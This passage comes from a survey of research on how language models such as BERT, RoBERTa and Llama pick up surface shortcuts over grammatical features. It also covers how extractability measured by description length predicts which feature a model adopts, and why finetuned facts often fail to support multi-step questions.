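BERT may also have learned a cruder rule than grammar, that a hypothesis is not entailed if it reorders the premise's words. In the examples Min and colleagues print, the hypothesis reorders them in all four non-entailed constructions on which BERT improved sharply, but not in the passives. The hypothesis also keeps the order in the pairs that test the other two rules of thumb, where accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose only from 0.05 to 0.23 and from 0.13 to 0.18.

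However, word order cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that relied on it alone would reject every entailed pair with a changed order. BERT accepted 67% of the entailed passives and 76% of pairs such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete". It must have used some grammar, since it usually distinguished reorderings that preserve the meaning from ones that do not.

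This spread to other constructions is stronger evidence of usable grammar than a successful probe. A probe for semantic roles is trained on role labels, and its success does not show that the model uses the roles. In this experiment, nobody labelled any roles, and the finetuned model gave the answers itself. Swapping subjects and objects in 1,215 sentences could not have taught it how relative clauses work, so it must have learned that in pretraining or from ordinary MNLI sentences. Finetuning a BERT with random weights on the same mixture would help separate these two sources, but Min and colleagues report no such run.

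They suspect that BERT fails on passives because it doesn't represent them adequately. But the added pairs may have misled the model by showing that a sentence's meaning changes when its nouns trade places, since turning an active sentence into a passive one moves the nouns and preserves the meaning. BERT's average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed passives fell from about 0.5 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

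Other results fit their reading better. When they added passive sentences instead of swapped ones, accuracy on non-entailed passives was still only 0.01. But McCoy and colleagues' BERT did very well across HANS after training on 30,000 pairs that covered every construction. This matches the prediction that BERT would need many examples of a construction it represents poorly.

The original failure also varies between runs. Accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects is not always 0%, and it averaged 19% over 100 runs of BERT on unmodified MNLI. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT finetuned on MNLI scored 9.5% on non-entailed overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while its accuracy on MNLI varied by only 0.2 points. MNLI accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which rule a particular run has learned.

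### Competition between a target feature and a shortcut

Min and colleagues found that a few hundred examples could make BERT use some of the grammar it had ignored. Lovering and colleagues wanted to predict how many examples a model would need. In their experiments, the target feature determines the label, and the shortcut goes with it in most of the training data. The training examples come in three kinds:

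- the target feature and the shortcut are both present, and the label is 1;
- neither is present, and the label is 0;
- only the shortcut is present, and the label is 0.

Training examples that contain the shortcut but not the target feature are evidence against relying on the shortcut. Without them, both features predict the labels perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Lovering and colleagues expected that when the target feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut, a model would need a smaller share of these examples in its training data to learn to use the target feature.

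#### Measuring extractability in bits

Two features may both be detectable with near-perfect accuracy, although one takes far more training data. To capture the difference, Lovering and colleagues used prequential description length, which Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had introduced to probing. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits them in blocks. For the first block there is no trained classifier yet, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain it after every block. The total cost is

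*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block. The sum runs over all later labels, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the latest classifier gives to the correct label *y*. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum. A feature that a classifier can learn from a few examples therefore has a short description length, which means high extractability.

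An invented example has 16 inputs with yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Each percentage is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

| Labels | Cost for the shortcut | Cost for the target feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, no classifier | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| 5–8, after training on 4 | 84%: 4 × 0.25 = 1 bit | 50%: 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| 9–16, after training on 8 | 97%: 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 bits | 71%: 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits |
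| Total | 5.4 bits | 12 bits |

Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the target feature's, here 5.4/12 = 0.45. A value below 1 means the shortcut is easier to learn. Without any learning, encoding the 16 labels would take 16 bits. A classifier that overfits can need more. If it gave each correct label in the second block a probability of only 1/8, those four labels would take 3 bits each, and the target feature's total would rise to 20 bits.

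Description length can reveal differences that accuracy does not show. In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on tags assigned to words at random, but the description length was about 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 bits for the random tags.

#### Four synthetic features

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits.

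| Target feature | Description length, thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

When the target was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples had the shortcut without the target. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, it kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. The last two description lengths exceed 200,000 bits, the length without any learning, because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks. The test is coarse because one feature is slightly easier to extract than the shortcut and the other three are hundreds of times harder.

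#### Twenty language datasets

For language, the task was to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The target feature was correct subject-verb agreement, correct use of words such as "ever" that need a negative context, or a correctly placed gap, as in "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts included particular words, sentence length, tense, and whether a noun was singular. In one dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A counterexample had the same singular noun but the wrong verb form, "wounds".

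Lovering and colleagues built 20 such datasets, each with 2,000 initial training examples, and varied the rate of shortcut-alone examples from 0% to 50%. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model had an almost perfect F-score (above 0.99). They then compared how the datasets ranked by this rate and by relative extractability. In a later summary, they instead compared relative extractability with the average test score.

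| Model | Correlation with the rate needed | Correlation with the average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Recurrent network with fixed word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

As expected, the easier the target feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed and the better they scored. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any counterexamples. The recurrent network's results are less informative because it could learn the target feature in isolation for only 11 of the 20 datasets, while BERT and T5 could do so for all 20.

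#### A probe that is itself a finetune

Voita and Titov kept the language model frozen and trained only the probe. Lovering and colleagues measured description length "without freezing any parameters", so their probe was a finetuned copy of the model. They measured how quickly the model learned each feature alone during finetuning, and then which feature it adopted when the two competed. The correlations are therefore between two results of finetuning.

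This is still useful, because researchers can measure the two features separately and predict which one the model will use. But it does not show that ordinary probes predict behaviour. A feature may be hard to read from a model's final hidden states but easy to learn when finetuning can change the layers below. Lovering and colleagues conclude that probing classifiers can be viewed as measures of a model's inductive biases, meaning its preferences among rules that fit the data. Their experiments support this for probes that finetune the whole model, but do not establish what a finetuned model will do when a probe on a frozen model identifies semantic roles with over 90% accuracy.

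The experiment may be circular in another way. In the language datasets, the target feature's description length comes from training a classifier to separate examples with both features from examples with the shortcut alone, which is the same distinction the model learns from counterexamples in the main experiment. If this overlap were driving the results, the target feature's description length alone should predict the rate of counterexamples needed. It does so only weakly, with correlations of 0.44 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone (−0.73) predicts the rate about as well as the ratio does, so for this model the experiment mainly shows that easier shortcuts take more counterexamples to overcome.

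The datasets also cover only three kinds of grammar. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses it more. They did not measure the extractability of word overlap and semantic roles in MNLI, so applying their explanation to HANS is an extrapolation.

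#### Rewards instead of labels

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, ran a similar experiment with rewards. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review and received a reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating of at least 6, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

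Relative extractability in the six main tasks ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, GPT-2 received high rewards on shortcut-alone prompts without seeing any in training. At ratios of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.19, it needed shortcut-alone prompts in training at rates of 1%, 5% and 50%, respectively.

GPT-2 often did poorly on prompts with only the target feature, which its training data did not include. It may have learned how to treat each kind of training prompt without learning which feature mattered. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs where training worked reasonably well.

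### How much pretraining a preference for grammar takes

If a model's preferences come from pretraining, more pretraining might change them. *Learning Which Features Matter* pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which had trained on about 30 billion.

Each of the 20 tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence labeled 0 had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two. A score of 1 meant the model consistently followed the grammatical rule, and −1 meant it consistently followed the surface rule.

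The researchers first checked whether the models could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Most could, even with little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two grammatical features, the presence of an adjective and a particular kind of verb construction. These checks also used finetuning, but the test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorising templates would not have helped.

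When both rules fitted the training data, the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly adopted the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface rule. The models with 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those with 10 million or 100 million switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those with 1 million never fully switched.

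A model thus needs much more pretraining to prefer a grammatical distinction than to be able to learn it. The figure of 30 billion words is a rough estimate. The public RoBERTa also trained on additional kinds of text, so the amount of text may not explain all of its advantage over the 1-billion-word models.

The preference also depended on the shortcut. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured a rule based on whether a sentence was in title case. A general preference for grammar does not stop a model from relying on surface rules in harder tasks. The researchers note that RoBERTa still does so in natural language inference, where the right answer depends on grammar, word meaning and world knowledge together.

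### Shortcuts that remain in the hidden states

Developers can also discourage a shortcut without adding counterexamples. In one family of debiasing methods, a deliberately weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model's training gives less weight to examples that the weak model gets right. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested how such training affects BERT's hidden states.

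They froze each model and trained a linear probe to tell whether a premise contained all the words of its hypothesis. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without learning, divided by the labels' description length. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract.

| Model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
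|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – |
| Finetuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 39% |
| Debiased on MNLI, eight versions | 3.6–4.9 | 53–75% |

All eight debiased models followed the shortcut less, yet the shortcut was easier to extract from each. Across models finetuned on MNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset, better performance on the matching part of HANS generally went with higher compression. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.75, though each was based on only seven or eight models. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods also raised compression. However, two debiased models finetuned on SNLI improved on HANS without higher compression than the ordinary finetuned model.

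A model may need to detect word overlap to override it, because overlap marks the pairs that require a closer reading. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular. The debiased models improved on HANS, but on average these properties were barely easier to extract from them than from the ordinary finetuned model.

These results do not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before finetuning. They show that a probe of a finetuned model cannot reveal which feature the model uses to answer. They also make it harder to explain the original failure with probes of the pretrained model. The linear probe of pretrained BERT recovered word overlap with 77% accuracy, compared with 90% for semantic roles in the earlier study. The two probes had different inputs and labels, so the figures are not strictly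 comparable, but they give no sign that overlap was the easier feature to extract.

### Larger models

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used MNLI and HANS again, this time with Llama-2-7B, which is about 60 times the size of the smaller BERT. They gave it a new classification head, finetuned it on MNLI, and then finetuned it further on pairs that another copy of Llama-2 had written. They expected the synthetic pairs to strengthen the overlap rule, but the extra training did not consistently make the model worse on HANS.

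As a check, they also selected synthetic pairs so that every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. After training on these pairs, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. A larger model can therefore still follow the shortcut when nothing in the finetuning data contradicts it. This data is more extreme than MNLI, where fewer than 2% of the entailed pairs have full overlap.

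Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that could be solved either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. On test examples where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%. When the training prompts stated that the first rule was the intended one, the model followed it in only 54% of tests that omitted the statement. A training method that also penalised the model for giving the right answer after a statement of the wrong rule raised this figure to 96%.

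Gao and colleagues also tested the model on medical diagnosis with five options. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. After ordinary finetuning, the model diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the same cases came with a misleading one. Their method raised accuracy with misleading suggestions to 45.2%. The model still followed misleading suggestions over the evidence, even though many suggestions in training had been wrong. Lovering and colleagues' account would predict this if a diagnosis is much harder to extract than a suggestion, but Gao and colleagues did not measure extractability. The model's errors without suggestions show that it also lacked some of the medical skill the task required.

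The finetuning method may also matter. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary finetuning with DPO, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. Across tasks in mathematics, instruction following and question answering, raising the share of data with a misleading pattern from 10% to 90% often, but not always, made the models worse. No method was the most robust on every task.

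## Facts taught in training and then needed for a new task

Prompt probes can count a model's lucky guesses as knowledge, and classifier probes do not show whether the model uses the information they detect. Some researchers therefore teach the model facts that are invented or too obscure for it to have learned already. They then know how often each fact appeared in training and how it was worded. They can also keep the answers to the test questions out of the training data, which is nearly impossible with text from the internet.

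### Invented biographies

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". Allen-Zhu and Li trained small networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on the biographies alone. They then finetuned the networks on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them with the same questions about the other half.

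A network trained on one biography per person learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly. Finetuning could also teach it to answer questions about the people in the finetuning data, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about everyone else, although their biographies had appeared in training just as often. A network five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name.

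Varied biographies largely solved the problem.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Varying some people's biographies also helps the network answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and finetuned the network only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The celebrities' biographies had apparently led the network to store everyone's facts in a form it could use to answer questions. Adding general text instead did not help.

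Including questions in pretraining also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in the questions about half of the people, the network correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

### Where probes find the attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states to find out what the varied wording had changed. They placed the probes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute appears, and tested whether the probes at each point could predict all the attributes still to come.

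In the network trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. In the network trained on five shuffled wordings, the probes were almost always right even when the text had revealed only the person's name.

The first network had therefore tied each attribute to the text before it. It might predict Meta Platforms from a birth date and a university, which together identify Anya as well as her name does. A question gives only the name, so the network can't use this link to answer it. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes on inputs that contained only a name. Across their many versions of the biographies, the probes' accuracy closely matched that of the finetuned networks.

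Probing and finetuning agree here. A LAMA-style prompt probe also gives the network little more than the name, so it would probably fail on the first network too, and most of these facts would not count as identifiable knowledge. The network can recite a text without being able to state the facts in it, so it holds them in a weaker sense than models hold the facts in the utilization gap.

A BERT-style network, which learns by filling in blanks, had a similar problem even with varied biographies. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on most attributes made up of several related words. When "WA" is blank in "Bellevue, WA", the word "Bellevue" is a better clue than the person's name, so the network learns to link the two words to each other rather than to the person.

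### Stating a birth date and classifying the month

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started from a network that had been trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography and could be finetuned to state nearly everyone's birth date. They finetuned it to answer questions like "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" and tested it on 50,000 other people. The network had read their biographies but had seen no questions about them.

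In a second version, half of the training answers gave the month first, as in "October. Yes." Special tokens indicated whether the network should write the month first or answer directly. In a third version, the network had to give the month as a number from 1 to 12.

| People in the finetuning data | Even or odd, answered directly | Even or odd, month written first | Number of the month, answered directly |
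|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| 5,000 | 67.3% | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| 25,000 | 86.4% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 8.3% |

The network needed tens of thousands of examples to reliably sort only twelve months into two groups without writing the month. Finetuning a network to give birth dates first did not help, and it scored 76.4% with 10,000 people. Training on a mixture of direct answers and answers with the month raised the accuracy of direct answers only to 80.3%.

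The last column shows that the network can retrieve the month in a single step. With 10,000 people, it gave the right month number 91.6% of the time, and that number determines whether the month is even. The network was slower to learn to sort the months into groups while retrieving them. Month numbers may be easier to learn because each one is a new name for a month the network already stores separately.

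Some of the errors at the top of the table have another source. After finetuning on 2,500 people, the network wrote the wrong month in about a third of its longer answers, even if it had already learned to state birth dates. Either the new question format had disrupted retrieval, or retrieval had not carried over to the new format. Repetition may also have contributed. Allen-Zhu and Li used 50,000 updates of 48 examples regardless of the number of people, so each of the 2,500 people appeared roughly a thousand times, and the network could have memorised their answers without learning the rule.

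The results for majors are more extreme. Allen-Zhu and Li assigned each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. After finetuning on 50,000 people, the network gave the correct score for the majors of people outside that group 91.7% of the time. When asked for the remainder after dividing the score by 5, it was right only 31.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the network wrote out the major before answering, its accuracy on the remainder rose to 99.3%.

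Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently learn even one step of reasoning about a stored fact unless they write the fact down first. Some of their wording is stronger than their figures support. They say that a network can barely beat chance at judging which of two majors is luckier, even with 2.5 million training examples, but their table reports 70% to 73% accuracy. Results also vary with the network's design. With 10,000 people, a Llama-style network reached 86.3% at telling even months from odd ones without writing the month first, about ten points more than a GPT-2 design of the same size.

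Writing the month first may help because the network then has more layers in which to use it. If the month becomes available only in the upper layers, few layers remain to work out whether its number is even. Once the network has written "October", the word enters the bottom layer as input and passes through every layer. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this explanation. If it is right, the classifiers in earlier sections may have the same problem, because they produce a label in one pass without writing anything first.

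Reversed questions were harder still. Networks trained on biographies that always gave the name first could almost never identify who was born on a certain date in a certain city, even when pretraining included similar questions. Networks succeeded only if the biographies gave some attributes before the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023, using people whose birth dates it gave correctly 99% of the time. When it had to answer only yes or no to whether one person was born before another, it was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950 but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that accuracy was lower for the shorter period because GPT-4 was trained on fewer examples from it. Another possible reason is that a rough idea of when someone lived is enough for many comparisons across fifty years but few across ten. In their printed examples, GPT-4 answered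 correctly after writing out the dates.

### Two-step questions about new facts

Models trained only on biographies may lack skills that ordinary pretraining provides. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* tested six pretrained Qwen and LLaMA models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The facts came from a biomedical and an academic database, and before finetuning the models could answer at most 6% of questions about them. The researchers finetuned each model on 1,000 facts at a time, each written as a question and answer.

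For example, one fact is that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos, and another is that the drug Mecasermin targets it. An example of a two-step question is "Which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos?" The answer to an intersection question is something that two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs.

After finetuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the individual facts. They answered 77% to 98% of the intersection questions but only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions. The researchers call this difference the Knowing–Using Gap. Intersection questions require little reasoning because the right answer is also the memorised answer for each of the two drugs. Two-step questions are harder because they never name the protein that connects the two facts.

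The low scores partly reflect the number of facts taught at once. When the researchers taught a model only the facts behind a single question, it answered about 30% of two-step questions after LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With full finetuning, the two Qwen models tested reached about 60%, but the two LLaMA models stayed near 30%. The marking was more lenient in these runs, so the scores are not strictly comparable with the others. When a model learned to answer the two-step question with LoRA, it did so about five or six epochs (passes through the training data) after memorising the facts.

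The questions also have a weakness, because many proteins are expressed in embryos and a model may correctly name one that is not on the list of accepted answers.

### Self-patching

To find out why two-step questions fail, the researchers used a form of activation patching. In general, activation patching copies a hidden state from one place in a model's computation to another to see whether the output changes. Many studies copy from a run that produced the right answer into one that did not. Self-patching needs no successful run because it moves a hidden state between layers of the same model on the same question:

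1. Run the two-step question through the finetuned model and save the hidden states of the first item, here "embryo", at one layer, for example layer 21.
2. Run the question again up to another layer, for example layer 14, and replace the hidden states of "embryo" there with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from the changed states and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every combination of source and target layer.

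A model with 28 layers has 784 combinations of source and target layers. In 28 of them the two layers are the same, so nothing changes. A question counts as recovered if any combination produces the right answer. By this measure, accuracy on two-step questions rose to between 18% and 54%, depending on the model and the database.

The most effective patches came from early or late layers, and nearly all went into middle layers. The researchers infer that finetuning stores new facts in layers where the computation for two-step reasoning does not use them. Once a model can recite the facts, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to spread them to other layers.

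Checks during training fit this account. In runs that eventually learned to answer the two-step question, at least one patch already produced the right answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of the LLaMA runs and 63% of the Qwen runs. Without a patch, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of the runs, respectively.

### Weighing the routing explanation

The recovery figures are an upper limit, as the researchers acknowledge. The method tries hundreds of patches and keeps the one that gives the right answer, so it works only when the answer is already known. A patch may also succeed by luck, since the model has recently memorised many names of drugs and proteins, and disturbing its computation may make it produce another of those names.

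As a control, the researchers inserted the hidden state of an item from an unrelated question. They also asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy on two-step questions from the biomedical database.

| Model | Unaided | Step-by-step prompt | Best irrelevant patch | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.078 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.114 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 0.542 |
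| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.390 | 0.194 | 0.504 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.126 | – | 0.207 | 0.404 |

The irrelevant patch always went into the layer it came from, so a model with 28 layers allowed only 28 attempts per question, against 756 for self-patching. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, irrelevant patches fixed about 8% of the failed questions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 756 irrelevant patches would fix about 89%, far more than self-patching did. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the attempts are not independent and the true figure must be much lower, but this control does not measure how much lower. A fair control would copy the unrelated item's hidden state between every pair of layers.

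Two other checks support the routing explanation more strongly. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the first item's tokens fixed 64% of a set of failed questions, while patching a random token fixed 14%. The number of attempts cannot explain this difference if every position had the same choice of layers, but changing the item that a question is about may simply affect the answer more. When the researchers took the hidden states from the single-fact training question instead of the two-step question, the same layer combinations tended to work (correlation 0.80). This suggests that the useful information is already present when the model recalls the fact.

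Even with the best patch for each question, more than half of the failures remained in every model and both databases. For the smallest LLaMA model on academic facts, 89% remained. The researchers point out that patching a single position may miss information spread over several. Or the model may have stored a fact in a form it can use only to answer the question it was trained on.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall 99.6% of the individual facts, so it should have been able to answer nearly every two-step question by recalling one fact and then the other. With step-by-step prompting, it answered only 39% correctly. Finetuning on short answers may have made it worse at following the instruction to reason in steps. On intersection questions, the prompt lowered accuracy from 77% to 40%, partly because answers without the required label counted as wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li had trained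 their networks to write the intermediate fact, which may be why writing it helped those networks so much more.

#### Aligning layers during training

The researchers then tried to prevent the problem during finetuning. They added a penalty to the usual loss that pulls the hidden state of the first item in a middle layer towards its hidden state in a later layer:

*L* = *L*<sub>answer</sub> + *λ* × mean of ‖*h*<sub>middle</sub> − *h*<sub>late</sub>‖² / ‖*h*<sub>late</sub>‖²

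*L*<sub>answer</sub> is the ordinary loss on the answer, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The mean is over the item's tokens. The middle layer is halfway up the stack, and the later layer is three quarters of the way up. The later state is a fixed target, so the penalty adjusts only the layers up to the middle one. This method requires neither the answers to two-step questions nor any patching of the finished model.

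| Model | Ordinary finetuning | With the penalty (*λ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.085 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.096 | 0.187 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.132 | 0.157 |

The improvement appeared in all twelve comparisons, three for each model, and recall of the individual facts stayed at about 98%. This is better evidence than the patching results because the method had no access to the answers during testing. However, the models still failed more than 80% of the two-step questions.

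In the pilot experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave an accuracy of 0.153, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 0.159, so moving knowledge from late layers to the middle cannot fully explain why the penalty helps. The second result could fit the finding that patches from early layers also work, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 ruined even the recall of single facts. Perhaps the penalty helps by keeping an item's hidden state similar across several layers, so that later computation can use it wherever it occurs. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the item had no effect, so the item's own position matters.

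### Edited facts in longer questions

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several editing methods on MQuAKE, a set of 3,000 counterfactual edits with questions that take two to four steps. After editing with ROME, a method that changes the weights where a fact seems to be stored, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts but only 12.5% of the multi-step ones.

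Errors add up over several steps, which explains part of the difference. If a model has an independent 61.5% chance of getting each step right, it will answer 38% of two-step questions correctly. ROME reached 17.8% on such questions. The rest of the difference could come from a failure to use the edited facts, although GPT-2 XL may also not know some of the unedited facts the questions require.

Zhao and colleagues found that two-step questions activate components in the middle and upper layers that direct questions do not. Their method estimates which connections matter for a chain of facts, then trains small additions only in the modules those connections join. With this method, GPT-2 XL answered 49.0% of the longer questions, compared with 25.6% for LoRA without this restriction. This supports the view that where a model stores a fact matters. But the method finds the connections using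 a prompt that chains together the facts of the case, which seems to be the same chain the test question follows. If so, it uses information that ROME and ordinary LoRA are not given.

Another method, CaKE, leaves the choice of components to training and adds artificial questions that require the new fact in several steps. It reached 40.5% on the same model. Training examples that require the knowledge can therefore produce much of the improvement. On GPT-J, a larger model, the two methods were close, at 59.3% and 56.3%, while ROME reached 23.2%.

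### Rote learning that carries over

Language models can sometimes use facts learned by repetition after very little further training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author". They first trained a model for up to 20 epochs on pairs of names with a meaningless token between them, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then finetuned it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

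After the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered with an accuracy of 0.36. One epoch of finetuning on 50 facts per relation, with a single wording of the question, raised this to 0.76 on wordings it had not seen. For the 50 facts left out of this finetuning, the average probability of the right answer under the training question also rose, from 0.18 to 0.79. Unrelated questions about the same people did not make the model produce the memorised names, so it had learned what the token stood for. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved.

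More memorisation led to better results. For the "author" relation, the finetuned model correctly answered 38% of questions about the remaining facts after 3 epochs of rote learning, 94% after 6 and 100% after 20. Even a single fact was enough for the second phase if the model trained on it for 8 epochs. The model then correctly answered every question about the other facts when the question used the training wording, and about three quarters when the wording was new.

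Two differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict the failure on single biographies. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the first person's name and the token come before the answer, so the model cannot tie the fact to a birth date or a university. Wu and colleagues also used models that had already learned in pretraining what a mother is and how people ask about one, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to learn the meaning of the questions during finetuning.

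The task is also easier than those on which other models failed, because the finetuned model only has to produce the name it memorised in response to a new question. This resembles giving the number of a birth month, which Allen-Zhu and Li's network learned fairly quickly. Wu and colleagues' main tests do not require the model to sort the answer into a group or combine it with another fact. They show that repeating a fact in training does not by itself limit the model to recalling it in its original wording, but they do not explain why models fail on two-step questions.

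### New facts that replace old ones

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested whether models draw the right conclusions from news. They invented a change for each of 1,000 real people, companies and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these articles, mixed with real news.

In a direct test, the models had to pick the new fact from four options. The best training method, which put text the model had generated about a subject before each article, reached 61% accuracy for Llama and 71% for Mistral. When the old fact was one of the options, accuracy fell to 45% for Llama and 35% for Mistral, and most of the trained models chose the old fact more often than the new one.

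For an indirect test, Li and Goyal wrote 60 questions that do not mention the subject of the change. One invented change was that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship. When asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, a model listed the festival first. Both models had identified every change covered by these questions in the direct test, but only 0.3% to 3.0% of the answers to the indirect questions reflected the new fact, while 78% to 85% reflected the old one.

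The first figure slightly understates the models' performance, because the remaining 15% to 22% of answers reflected neither fact, and leaving the festival off the list would be a correct response. When the prompt included the relevant articles, 70% of answers reflected the new fact and 26% the old one, so reasoning about the change was difficult even when the model did not have to remember it.

The questions also reverse the direction of the news articles, starting from the sponsor rather than the festival. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had failed on reversed questions even when no older fact competed with the new one. Li and Goyal's result therefore combines the effects of reversal, competition and reasoning, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

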